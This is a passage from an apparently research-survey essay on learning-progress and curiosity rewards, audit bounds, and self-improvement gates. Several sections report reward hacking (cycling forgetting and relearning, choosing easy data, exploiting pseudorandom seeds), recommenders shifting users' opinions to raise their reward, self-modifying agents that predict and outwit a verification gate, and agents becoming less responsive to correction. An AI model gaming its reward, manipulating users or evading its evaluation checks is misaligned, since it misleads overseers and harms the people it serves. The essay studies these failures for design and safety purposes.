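N is inside a logarithm, so increasing it has little effect at first. Going from a thousand reachable models to a million raises 2Δ_n from 0.94 to 1.20. But N can grow very fast. Suppose the agent is a fixed language model that can change only a ten-word prompt, with each word chosen from 50,000. It can reach 50,000^10 states, which raises 2Δ_n to 3.04. An agent that starts at 2.30 can score at most 2.30, which is below 3.04, so even a perfect panel score would be compatible with no real improvement.

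Researchers call such a bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that bounds for prompts can have this problem, and says that classical bounds fail for large language models mainly because the models have so many parameters.

A neural network's weights vary continuously, so N is infinite and the formula doesn't apply directly. Mittal and Gupta instead group states whose losses are nearly the same and count the groups. For linear models with d adjustable numbers, the logarithm of that count grows roughly in proportion to d, and the panel has to grow at the same rate.

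For large networks, the size of the panel is not the only problem. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that any bound of this type is vacuous if it covers every function an overparameterized network (one with far more parameters than it needs to fit its data) can represent. Such a network can fit any set of labels, including random ones. F therefore contains a network that answers every panel item correctly and does badly on everything else, and Δ_n has to cover that network even if no real training run would produce it.

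Leaving such networks out by counting only those that training produces doesn't always make the bound useful. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases where every classifier in the set had a test error below some small ε, but the best guarantee of this type still allowed an error above 1 − ε. Their examples don't prove that every network behaves like this, but they make it unsafe to assume that a smaller F will give a useful bound.

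Other ways of counting give finite answers. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces ln N with the length of a code that describes the trained model. To keep the code short, they train a student model on samples it generates itself and record only which samples a stronger teacher model picks. For language models trained on the usual amount of data for their size, the code is about one bit per parameter, which is short enough to give meaningful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

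They get those guarantees by comparing the code with a large training set, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. An audit panel is far smaller. For a model with a billion parameters at one bit each, the simplest form of their bound would require about 33 billion panel items to bring 2Δ_n down to 0.94.

This count is also too pessimistic for a sealed panel, because the code has to describe everything the model knows, including what it learned from a stream unrelated to the panel. Only information from the panel can make the model overfit the panel. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) counts that information directly. Its method adjusts a language model using only the results of comparisons, such as whether a new version beats the old one on the whole dataset. If the random seed is fixed, b yes-or-no results can lead to at most 2^b different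 models, no matter how many parameters the method changes.

This means the earlier calculation for Mittal and Gupta's panel allowed little feedback. Ten yes-or-no results can lead to 1,024 different models, which is already more than N = 1,000. After 100 results, 2Δ_n is 2.46 and the bound is vacuous for the puzzle-solving agent. After 1,000 results, the panel would need about 34,000 items to return to 0.94. Signed audit progress also gives the agent a number at each step, which usually carries more information than a yes or no.

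The bound is "horizon-free" only if the scores don't influence which models the agent builds. If designers list the candidate models before they draw the panel, the agent can move among them for a million steps and the bound stays the same. If the scores do influence which models the agent builds next, every score enlarges F, and by Labiad and colleagues' count Δ_n grows roughly with the square root of the number of scores. This is still much better than adding up a separate error for each step. Mittal and Gupta list vacuous neural classes, and powerful models with access to a reusable panel, among the cases where their guarantee disappears.

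### The target in another form

The most basic objection to signed audit progress is that it restates the target, so it can't show whether a learner's own signal could stand in for the test. Its formula takes the audit loss as an input, which is the plainest case of circularity by reading. And because the agent can't change its starting loss, maximizing total progress is the same as minimizing the final audit loss, E(θ_T).

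A theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests why the guarantee has this drawback. Trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. This requirement still holds if we consider only policies with near-best proxy scores. The theorem doesn't strictly cover signed audit progress, but the pattern is the same. Nobody can raise the exact total while making the audit result worse, because the two are the same quantity.

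Mittal and Gupta could fairly reply that they never aimed for independence. They call the reward an accounting signal, and designers can learn from the accounting. The telescoping proof is elementary, but it shows that a progress reward must subtract for rises in loss and use one fixed test. The finite-panel theorem goes beyond accounting by connecting a score that designers can observe to an improvement that they can't. Because the reward arrives after every step, it can also show which kind of practice helped. In Mittal and Gupta's design, a separate scheduler uses this information to choose what to practise.

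Neither theorem implies that the agent will learn anything. An agent that never changes earns zero and satisfies both of them perfectly.

An earlier version of this drive ran into that problem. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, tested a range of progress signals for choosing which task a network should train on next. One of them, target prediction gain, was the fall in loss on a fresh example x′ from the final task:

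ν = L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′)

Here L is the loss on a single example, and θ and θ′ are the network before and after a training step. They observed that this might seem the most accurate of their measures so far, but tends to be very noisy. It also gives poor guidance early in training, when the network can't yet improve on the hard task and should be practising something it can master. A student new to algebra will get nothing right on a calculus exam for weeks, even if she is learning the algebra she needs. A reward based on the exam would give her no reason to continue, but one based on her own exercises would.

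Graves and colleagues also cut off unusually large and small rewards and rescaled the rest to lie between −1 and 1, which keeps learning stable. The altered rewards no longer add up to the first loss minus the last. Designers who want Mittal and Gupta's guarantee need to keep a record of the unaltered rewards, and even then the guarantee applies to that record, not to the altered rewards the agent pursues.

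### Why a second test is still necessary

Once panel scores have shaped the agent, a good panel score can mean either that the agent has improved or that it has adapted to the panel's items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a 2026 paper on research agents, notes that the gap between measured and true loss can in principle be large after many rounds of feedback from the same validation set.

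*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports this ambiguity in coding agents that were improving software for recordings of Quran recitation. In the first study, a higher score on the agents' objective could have come from either a better algorithm or a memorized evaluation set. For the second study, the experimenters made one fixed split of the recordings, with 151 for the agents to optimize on and 107 held out. They told the agents that the held-out recordings existed, but scored the final software on them only after each run ended.

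*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of research agents that uses three evaluation sets. Scores on the first guide the search, and scores on the second select the final model after the search ends. Neither the agents nor the program that directs them receives scores on the third. Mittal and Gupta's panel would belong with the first set, because its scores guide the agent while it is learning.

A second panel is also statistically much stronger for large models. Suppose designers keep 512 new items aside and use them once, after training, to score both the first and the final agent. The change in loss on each item lies between −4.6 and 4.6, a range of 9.2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

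e = 9.2 × √(3.69 / 1,024) ≈ 0.55

With 95% confidence, the measured improvement is within 0.55 of the true improvement. As with any untouched test, this margin doesn't depend on how many states the agent could have reached, as long as the designers don't use the result to choose another drive and then score the next agent on the same items.

Mittal and Gupta describe their contribution as "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee", and say that an agent can stay within the 2Δ_n budget without being safe. They see the main risk as overclaiming, where someone uses the reward without a sealed audit or a finite budget and treats the rising total as proof of real improvement.

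## The view that separation is never complete

Both views so far rely on a boundary between the learner and the target. Schmidhuber's designers choose a drive without looking at target scores, and Mittal and Gupta's agent can't alter or inspect its audit. A third view is that no such boundary is complete, because some connections between the two don't appear in the drive's formula. The arguments for this view come from reward design, the study of agents' incentives, and the theory of what programs can decide about one another.

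### Choosing a drive by its results

Singh and colleagues defined the best reward for an agent as the one that yields the highest fitness, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a search:

r* = argmax over r in R_A of E[F(h)]

R_A is the set of rewards that agent A could have, h is everything that happens in one lifetime, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. E is the average over many environments. In effect, designers give the agent each possible reward in turn, run it for many lifetimes, and keep the reward with the highest average fitness, r*. The agent pursues r* without needing access to F.

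In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each worm lay at the end of a corridor, and the bird could see it only by going there. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps. The researchers searched over rewards with two terms, one for having just eaten and one for doing something the bird had not done recently in its current square. The second term was

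1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. It depends only on the bird's own history.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Average worms per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before. The best reward put most of its weight on a term for neglected actions. That term doesn't include worms, but the researchers set its weight by counting worms.

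Another experiment shows even more clearly that selection can carry information. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a room with two boxes, which contained food only in the last 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards made the agent open boxes from the start, so it was ready when the food arrived. Nothing in the first half of its life could have taught it that boxes would matter, so that knowledge came from the search, which had scored whole lifetimes. Choosing one reward out of 54,000 conveys less than 16 bits, about as much as two typed characters, but it was enough to give the agent a large head start.

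The exact numbers in a reward can matter as much as its form. In the 2009 study, Singh and colleagues measured fitness by how often an agent was not hungry, and a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of values around it helped. A progress drive also has numbers to set, such as the gap between the two averages of past error it compares. Tuning them on target scores is the same kind of selection as choosing the thirst penalty by fitness.

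The effect on the final score depends on how many candidates the designers compare. Suppose they fix ten versions of a drive in advance, train an agent with each, and keep the agent with the best score on a panel of 512 items. By the finite-panel formula with N = 10, the winner's true loss is within 0.35 of its score, compared with 0.28 for a single agent on an untouched panel. With 54,000 versions, the margin is 0.55. Designers can allow for this selection if they know how many versions they compared and didn't use early scores to invent later ones.

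### What an outer loop can reveal

Selection can also change how an agent behaves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish incentives that are present from those a learner will act on. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. For example, fitting a model to the test items would always improve its test score. Keeping those items out of training hides this incentive but doesn't remove it.

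Krueger and colleagues tested this with a learner that predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Ordinary training, which responds only to the current error, almost never led the learner to do this. They then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They didn't change the measure of performance, but with large populations the learners often began to predict the second number less accurately, which made the first easier to predict at the next step.

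They found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a recommender had to be fairly good at predicting users' interests to exploit its effect on them. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it shows that selection can amplify such a change, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

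The same could happen to an agent that pursues only its own progress. If designers keep whichever agents score best on the target, they also keep any habit that makes the target easier to reach.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes mostly benefited others. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in their simple tests, but it didn't work well in the recommender. Removing the outer loop isn't a complete solution either. In another test, an agent that was supposed to care only about its current reward could give up some of that reward to increase the next one. A standard algorithm with no outer loop did so 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

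### Choosing on other tasks

Designers can avoid selecting on target scores by choosing a drive on one set of tasks and testing it on another. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*. They searched about 26,000 short programs for computing a curiosity reward and scored each by how many different squares an agent visited in a simple grid world. The best program trained a network to predict the agent's actions and rewarded the agent when its prediction changed sharply from one moment to the next.

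They then tried the 16 best programs on two simulated walking robots. The table gives the average reward per attempt, as a range of one standard deviation around the mean:

| Curiosity reward | Four-legged robot | One-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Chosen in the grid world | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

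Programs chosen for exploring a grid did about as well on walking robots as human-designed methods. This is good evidence that a drive can be useful well beyond the tasks on which designers chose it.

The separation was not complete, however. Alet and colleagues also needed a formula for combining curiosity with the task reward, and they developed it on a spacecraft-landing game that they then used as one of their tests. The tests on walking robots avoided this overlap, but those agents still received the task reward, with a weight that grew during training, so curiosity wasn't their only reward. The search also couldn't express drives based on learning progress, so it is unknown whether those would transfer as well.

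Even so, the method answers the argument from selection. If designers choose a drive using only other tasks, the final test scores don't influence it. Their choice of tasks will reflect what they already believe about the target, but knowing in general what they want doesn't bias the final score.

### Changing what the test measures

Separate tasks don't help if the agent can change what the final test measures. Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyse this in *Agent Incentives* (2021) using causal influence diagrams, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses. The diagrams have three kinds of node, for the agent's decisions, its utility (what it tries to maximize), and everything else. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

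Suppose a news recommender rewards itself for getting better at predicting clicks, and its designers test it with a survey that asks users whether it serves their interests. The recommender decides which posts to show. Posts influence users' opinions, opinions influence clicks, and clicks are the data from which the recommender learns:

posts → opinions → clicks → learning state → progress reward

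Another arrow runs from posts directly to clicks, because people respond to what they see, and one runs from opinions to the survey score. The progress reward is the agent's utility, and its formula uses clicks and predictions but not opinions or the survey.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a quantity X if its effect on X alone could change its utility. In symbols, every optimal policy satisfies

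E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes, and U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value that decision d would give it, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

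Without such a chain, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so the agent has no incentive to change X. The proof also shows that for any diagram with such a chain, some choice of numbers gives the agent that incentive. A chain therefore shows only that the incentive is possible.

In the recommender's diagram, no arrow leads from the survey score to the progress reward, so the agent has no incentive to improve its score. But opinions lie on the chain from posts to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to change the opinions that the survey measures. A recommender rewarded for accuracy could benefit from making its users predictable, but one rewarded for progress would run out of reward once they were predictable. It could do better by repeatedly shifting their tastes in ways it can learn.

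Other systems whose outputs affect the world raise the same problem. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) considers a question-answering system that may have an incentive to influence events with its answers rather than just predict them.

The criterion also explains how an outer loop can reintroduce an incentive that the agent lacks. If the choice of drive is the decision and the survey score is the utility, then the decision affects the posts, which affect opinions, which affect the score. Selection can therefore favour drives that change opinions, even when the agent's own reward gives it no reason to change them.

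### Removing the incentive

For a recommender that maximizes clicks, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing its reward on the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' preferences, so that changing users' real opinions does not increase its reward. The model has to predict what users would click if earlier posts had not affected them. Designers can train it on how people respond to each post when they see it on its own. For a progress drive, the equivalent is to measure improvement on records collected before the recommender started work.

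*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) changes the agent's objective instead. In its example, a person is standing on a short path to cold ice-cream. The agent can push the person into a river or take a longer path for a smaller reward. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. The altered objective values each action as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing brings no benefit and the agent takes the longer path.

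Both methods require designers to know which things affect which. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagrams don't show how strong different incentives are relative to each other, and are hard to use when causal relationships change over time. A further difficulty is that a progress drive's reward runs out once the agent has learned what it can from a fixed set of records.

Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects either. If a student's choice of reading affects the exam but not her practice questions, she has no incentive to change the exam, but her choice still changes it. The criterion is therefore good for finding one cause of circularity by influence, but designers still need to check whether the target has changed.

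### An agent that can predict its gate

The argument from self-reference is about agents that change their own programs. A gate is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, and designers want it to accept every real improvement and nothing else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate can do this for all programs if it must always reach a decision.

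In their model, p is the current program and q is the proposed replacement. The true score J(p) is 1 if p finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it is 0. The gate V(p, q) outputs 1 to accept q and 0 to reject it. To prove the theorem, start with a program p that outputs 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict requires:

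- If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0.
- If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement. If it rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. To run the gate on itself, q needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such a program exists. Moser and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean.

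The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one achievable score is higher than another. It also rules out a gate that only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one.

A gate can avoid every bad change by rejecting everything, or keep every good one by accepting everything. A more useful compromise is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements.

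Hiding the gate from the agent makes q harder to build, because q works by consulting the gate. But q still exists, so the gate still can't be right about every program. Moser and colleagues describe hiding as a defence against a specific attacker. It weakens with use, because an agent can learn to predict the gate from queries, leaked transcripts or past decisions. The theorem also applies to random gates. If a random gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, a computer could calculate its exact chance of accepting each change and use that to build a perfect gate, which the theorem shows is impossible.

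This is weaker support for the third view than it may seem. The theorem limits what a gate can decide, but doesn't show that information about every test must reach the agent. Moser and colleagues accept that an agent can't use this construction if it generates its changes with no feedback from the gate and no way to model it, though they call this a strong restriction. The theorem also doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

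### Accepted updates that make an agent worse

Designers can avoid the impossibility by limiting evaluation. Suppose the gate counts only answers that arrive within T steps, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time for generating each one. The gate can then run every proposal and accept one that improves the time-limited score. The contrary program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate, which itself runs proposals for up to T steps each, so q can't finish in time and scores 0.

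The guarantee now applies only to the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues show how far that can drift from the true one. Take ten tasks, each worth one point for a correct answer. The first agent solves all ten but always takes longer than T steps. Each update makes it fast on one more task and makes it fail another:

| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
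|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts every update according to its own measure, which rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. This does not require any agent to predict or deceive the gate.

Moser and colleagues say their theorems concern the worst case. They don't claim that any particular system is broken, that self-improvement is impossible, or that nobody can build a useful gate for a restricted setting. To check for drift in practice, they suggest using a short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally testing again with a longer one. In the example, a limit long enough to include the slow answers would give the first agent 10 points and the last one 5.

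For that check to work, designers need to keep the earlier agents, or at least their scores on the longer test. The last agent gets 5 points under either limit, so testing it alone would not reveal a problem. An agent could also drift in the same way on tasks that exceed the longer limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly drift could grow if an agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

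A thorough test of an agent's answers can miss damage to its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent that modifies itself could perform as well as before while becoming less responsive to correction. Their case is mostly theoretical, with a small study on synthetic data. One check they propose is to give the agent a batch of corrections and see how much it changes. Such damage matters especially for an agent with a progress drive, because a change to how it learns or measures its errors can also change the reward it pursues.

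## Ways to raise the drive without useful learning

Ordinary training is enough for an agent to collect reward without learning anything useful, if the reward can rise for some other reason. The agent doesn't have to rewrite its own program. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose an agent's loss on a fixed set of questions moves back and forth between 1.0 and 1.5. If its reward counts only improvements, the agent earns 0.5 each time the loss falls and receives no penalty when it rises. After a hundred cycles it has earned 50 and is no better at the questions than when it started.

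Some versions of learning progress reward a change in either direction, so the agent would also earn 0.5 for forgetting, and a hundred cycles of learning and forgetting would earn it 100.

Mittal and Gupta measured the effect in 20 runs by cycling a model between better and worse states. On average, the model finished slightly worse than it began, with signed progress of −0.072. The clipped reward, which counts every rise in loss as zero, added up to 1.417 over the same steps. The experiment shows how badly a clipped reward overstates progress, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn to forget on purpose, because Mittal and Gupta imposed the cycle themselves.

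The remedy is to charge the agent for every rise in loss, so that the gains and losses in a cycle cancel.

### Choosing easy data

That remedy works only if the agent's reward includes the rises in loss. Suppose an agent studies algebra and botany, with a loss of 1.5 on algebra and 1.0 on botany. Practising either subject lowers its loss by 0.5 and raises the other's by 0.5. If the agent's reward is signed progress on the subject it is practising, it can alternate forever and earn 0.5 at every step, while its average loss stays at 1.25. Forgetting never reduces the reward, because each subject's loss rises only while the agent is practising the other.

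Schmidhuber's 1991 test, which compares the error before and after learning from a single situation, has this weakness. The regional measure that Oudeyer and colleagues gave their robot is less vulnerable because it compares new errors in a region with earlier errors in the same region. An agent that returned to algebra would first lose 0.5 for having become worse at it, and only then earn the 0.5 back.

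Mittal and Gupta scored the same training in two ways. Progress came to between 29 and 30 on the agent's own stream, but about 0.73 on the sealed audit. Their loss could not exceed 4.6, so no agent could have scored more than that on a single fixed test. The total on the agent's own stream could exceed this limit only because the data changed from step to step.

They also varied how biased the stream was. The fortyfold gap appeared even with no bias, so most of it came from scoring each step on different data rather than from a preference for easy data. With the strongest bias, the agent's audit loss rose slightly.

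Designers can prevent this by measuring progress on a fixed set of items, which doesn't have to be the target. The student could retake the same quiz on all ten subjects every Sunday. Her drive would still be independent of the exam, although she could earn reward only for learning what the quiz covers.

### Noise

Noise attracts an agent whose reward is prediction error, and rewarding improvement should remove the attraction. The puzzle experiment in which Mittal and Gupta measured that attraction also shows how much it matters for what an agent learns. A quarter of the puzzle families were pure noise. The same scheduler chose what to practise in each case, and only the reward it received was different. The table gives the results for six of the rules they compared, averaged over 20 runs:

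| Rule for choosing practice | Accuracy on the audit | Practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable puzzles only | 0.391 | 0% |
| Signed audit progress | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

Random network distillation rewards unfamiliar observations, which it detects by measuring how badly one network predicts the output of another, randomly initialized network. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards prediction error, but only on features that help identify which action the agent took.

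Prediction error left the agent less accurate than one that chose at random. Audit progress improved accuracy, but this effect was much smaller. Its lead over uniform sampling was 0.011, or about one extra correct cell in every 90. There was little more to gain, since even the agent that knew which puzzles were learnable was only 0.015 ahead of uniform sampling.

Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead in accuracy is narrow and base their argument on the smaller share of practice that went to noise. But that share is a poor measure of learning. Among the rules without advance information about which puzzles were learnable, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module devoted the smallest share of practice to noise, yet its agent still did worse than one that chose at random, so it must have practiced the wrong puzzles.

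The experiment also doesn't test an independent drive, because the winning reward was computed from audit scores. Hou and colleagues' experiments with mazes and games come closer to testing one, since their drive used only the agent's own prediction errors.

### Learnable but useless patterns

An agent can also make real progress on something that nobody needs. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes an extreme case, which it credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a small starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose an agent stores a sequence of 2^n bits generated from an n-bit seed. Without the seed, the agent can't find any pattern, so it needs about 2^n bits of storage. If it then reads the seed, it can replace the whole sequence with the seed and the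 generator's code.

With a 40-bit seed, the sequence is about a trillion bits long. The agent therefore earns about a trillion bits of compression progress for reading a seed that fits in five typed characters. It could then repeat this with a new seed.

Penalizing rises in loss wouldn't stop this, because the agent doesn't forget anything. Rewarding improvement instead of error wouldn't either, because the sequence has a short description and the agent really does compress it. Measuring progress on a fixed set of items would work if the set contained no such sequences, but the agent would then get no reward for a useful discovery unless it helped with those items.

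Looks points out that the problem disappears for an agent with unlimited time. Such an agent could write a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits, so being told the seed would save it almost nothing. The saving is still tiny if compressors are also penalized for the logarithm of their running time. But Schmidhuber designed compression progress for agents that don't have time for such a search, so the problem remains for them.

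Looks suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, with no reward for pseudorandom sequences and more for books or human faces. This is sensible, but the drive then no longer measures progress alone, because someone has to choose the weights and will base them on what they want the agent to know. The drive can still be independent of the test if they choose the weights from general knowledge, but adjusting them until the test score rises introduces circularity by selection.

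His example is only a thought experiment, meant as a criticism of Schmidhuber's account of what people find interesting, but it is still a clear counterexample to the idea that learning is always worth rewarding. There are also much more ordinary cases, such as the student who learns card tricks.

### Uninformative variety

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask whether an agent that perfectly maximizes an intrinsic reward would gather the most informative experience available. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it has to choose between two permanent modes:

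- In inspection mode, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display then stays off.
- In play mode, the machine gives no report, but its display responds to buttons with digits and colours. The button determines the digit and a coin toss determines the colour, as the agent already knows.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. Viteri and colleagues compare the modes by asking whether an agent could use its record from one to produce a convincing record from the other. An agent that inspected can produce a convincing record of play by tossing its own coins for the colours and copying in what the alarm did. An agent that played can't reproduce the inspection report, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. The agent can only guess, and in the worst case it will be wrong at least half the time.

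Inspection therefore strictly dominates play. This comparison doesn't refer to any target, but it matters for all of them, because the record from inspection is at least as useful as the record from play for any later decision about the alarm.

Several well-known rewards lead the agent to play anyway. One is a bonus for rare observations, equal to 1/√(c + 1) for something the agent has seen c times before. An agent that plays keeps seeing varied observations on the display, while one that has inspected sees almost only zeros. By the paper's formulas, inspecting can earn at most 22 over 100 steps, and playing can guarantee at least 24. The paper proves that the best policy skips inspection whenever the agent collects this bonus for 64 steps or more.

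An agent rewarded for surprise also plays, because each coin toss earns it one bit of reward no matter how many it has seen. An agent rewarded for empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect what it observes, plays too, because the display responds to the buttons only when it is active.

These results are about the best possible policy under each reward, so better training wouldn't fix them. They come from a machine designed to produce them, so they don't show how often real environments offer such a choice. None of these rewards is for learning, but Viteri and colleagues also tried four rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs. With any discounting of future rewards, all four led the agent to inspect, which supports rewarding learning over novelty.

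### Drawn-out learning

The four belief-change rewards give different results in a second example, where the agent doesn't know which of 16 four-bit strings is the true one. It can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the total reward for each choice without discounting:

| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
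|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared change in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute (size of the change in probability) | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared change in the square root of probability) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes in probability, so it can be larger when the agent learns less. At first each string has a probability of 1/16. If the agent learns all four bits at once, the true string gains 15/16 and the other fifteen lose 1/16 each, for a total of 15/8, or about 1.88. If it learns a single bit, half of the remaining strings drop to zero and the other half double in probability. Those changes add up to 1 however many strings are left, so learning three bits one at a time gives a reward of 3, more than learning all four at once.

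Information gain avoids this because it is the fall in entropy, and entropy depends only on the agent's current beliefs. The agent starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, so it can earn at most 4 bits on average, however it learns. The Brier reward has the same property, with the sum of the squared probabilities in place of entropy. Total absolute and Hellinger rewards also depend on the agent's intermediate beliefs, and they are higher for the slower choice, both without discounting and with any discount factor of at least 0.9.

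Viteri and colleagues prove a general result in favour of information gain. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, then a strictly more informative way of acting earns strictly more total information gain. The same is true of the Brier reward. The proof is for undiscounted totals and assumes exact Bayesian beliefs, which large neural networks don't have.

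The drive can fail when there are infinitely many possible worlds. In the alarm example, an agent that waits forever gains two bits on average whether or not it inspects, so without discounting or a time limit it has no reason to prefer inspection.

Compression progress is a less reliable signal of useful learning. In another example from the same paper, one button reveals an unknown bit about the world and the other reveals the result of a coin toss. In both cases the machine repeats the answer forever, so a compressor without information about which button is which can't distinguish the two histories. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any such compressor, some wiring of the buttons lets a policy earn the maximum compression progress without ever learning the bit. They prove this for one of the best policies, not all of them, and a compressor given the wiring might do better.

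Total compression progress can also keep growing indefinitely. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, but the history grows before the next comparison, so successive terms don't cancel. Viteri and colleagues construct an artificial description language in which the agent earns at least one unit of progress at every step after the first, whatever it does.

One proposed score rises with every strict improvement in exploration, but no algorithm can compute it in general. In 22 small planning problems, a simplified version led to better evidence than the Brier reward in 18, tied in two and did worse in two. There were no wins in an earlier benchmark, so the score's practical value is still uncertain.

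### Rewards built from a potential

The main reply to these problems is to make the reward a difference in some potential, as in the reward shaping of Ng and colleagues, so that the agent can't profit from going round in a circle. Their potential depends on the state of the environment, whereas a progress drive depends on what the agent has learned. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the idea to the agent's whole history. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that begins unsure which environment it is in, so its state includes everything it has observed. They give the agent an extra reward of

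F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Here h_t is the history up to step t, φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γ^T φ(h_T) − φ(h_0), so rises and falls in the potential along the way cancel. Information gain fits this form when γ is 1, with negative entropy as the potential. The absolute and Hellinger rewards don't fit it, so an agent can earn more from them by taking a longer route.

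Lidayan and colleagues consider an outer process that searches for good learning algorithms. They prove that if the extra reward is a difference in potential, the algorithm that does best with it is also the best without it. They also prove that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this in every environment.

The second is about an ordinary agent learning a policy, and it also requires that the potential be bounded and never fall during training. Within one episode, the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, and all policies share the same start. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, it has to level off, so eventually no policy can gain more than some tiny amount ε from the potential at the end. From then on, the policy that looks best with the extra reward is within ε of the best policy for the task itself.

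The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, designers have to add the remaining extra rewards at its last step. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the levelling off takes.

Lidayan and colleagues placed an agent in a row of eight states, with a reward at the far end and a noisy television near the start. When they gave enough weight to a bonus for prediction error, the agent reliably got stuck at the television. They then replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was a fixed measure of how unfamiliar each state was, and the other was the agent's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. The agent learned to reach the reward sooner than it did with no bonus, and it didn't get stuck at the television.

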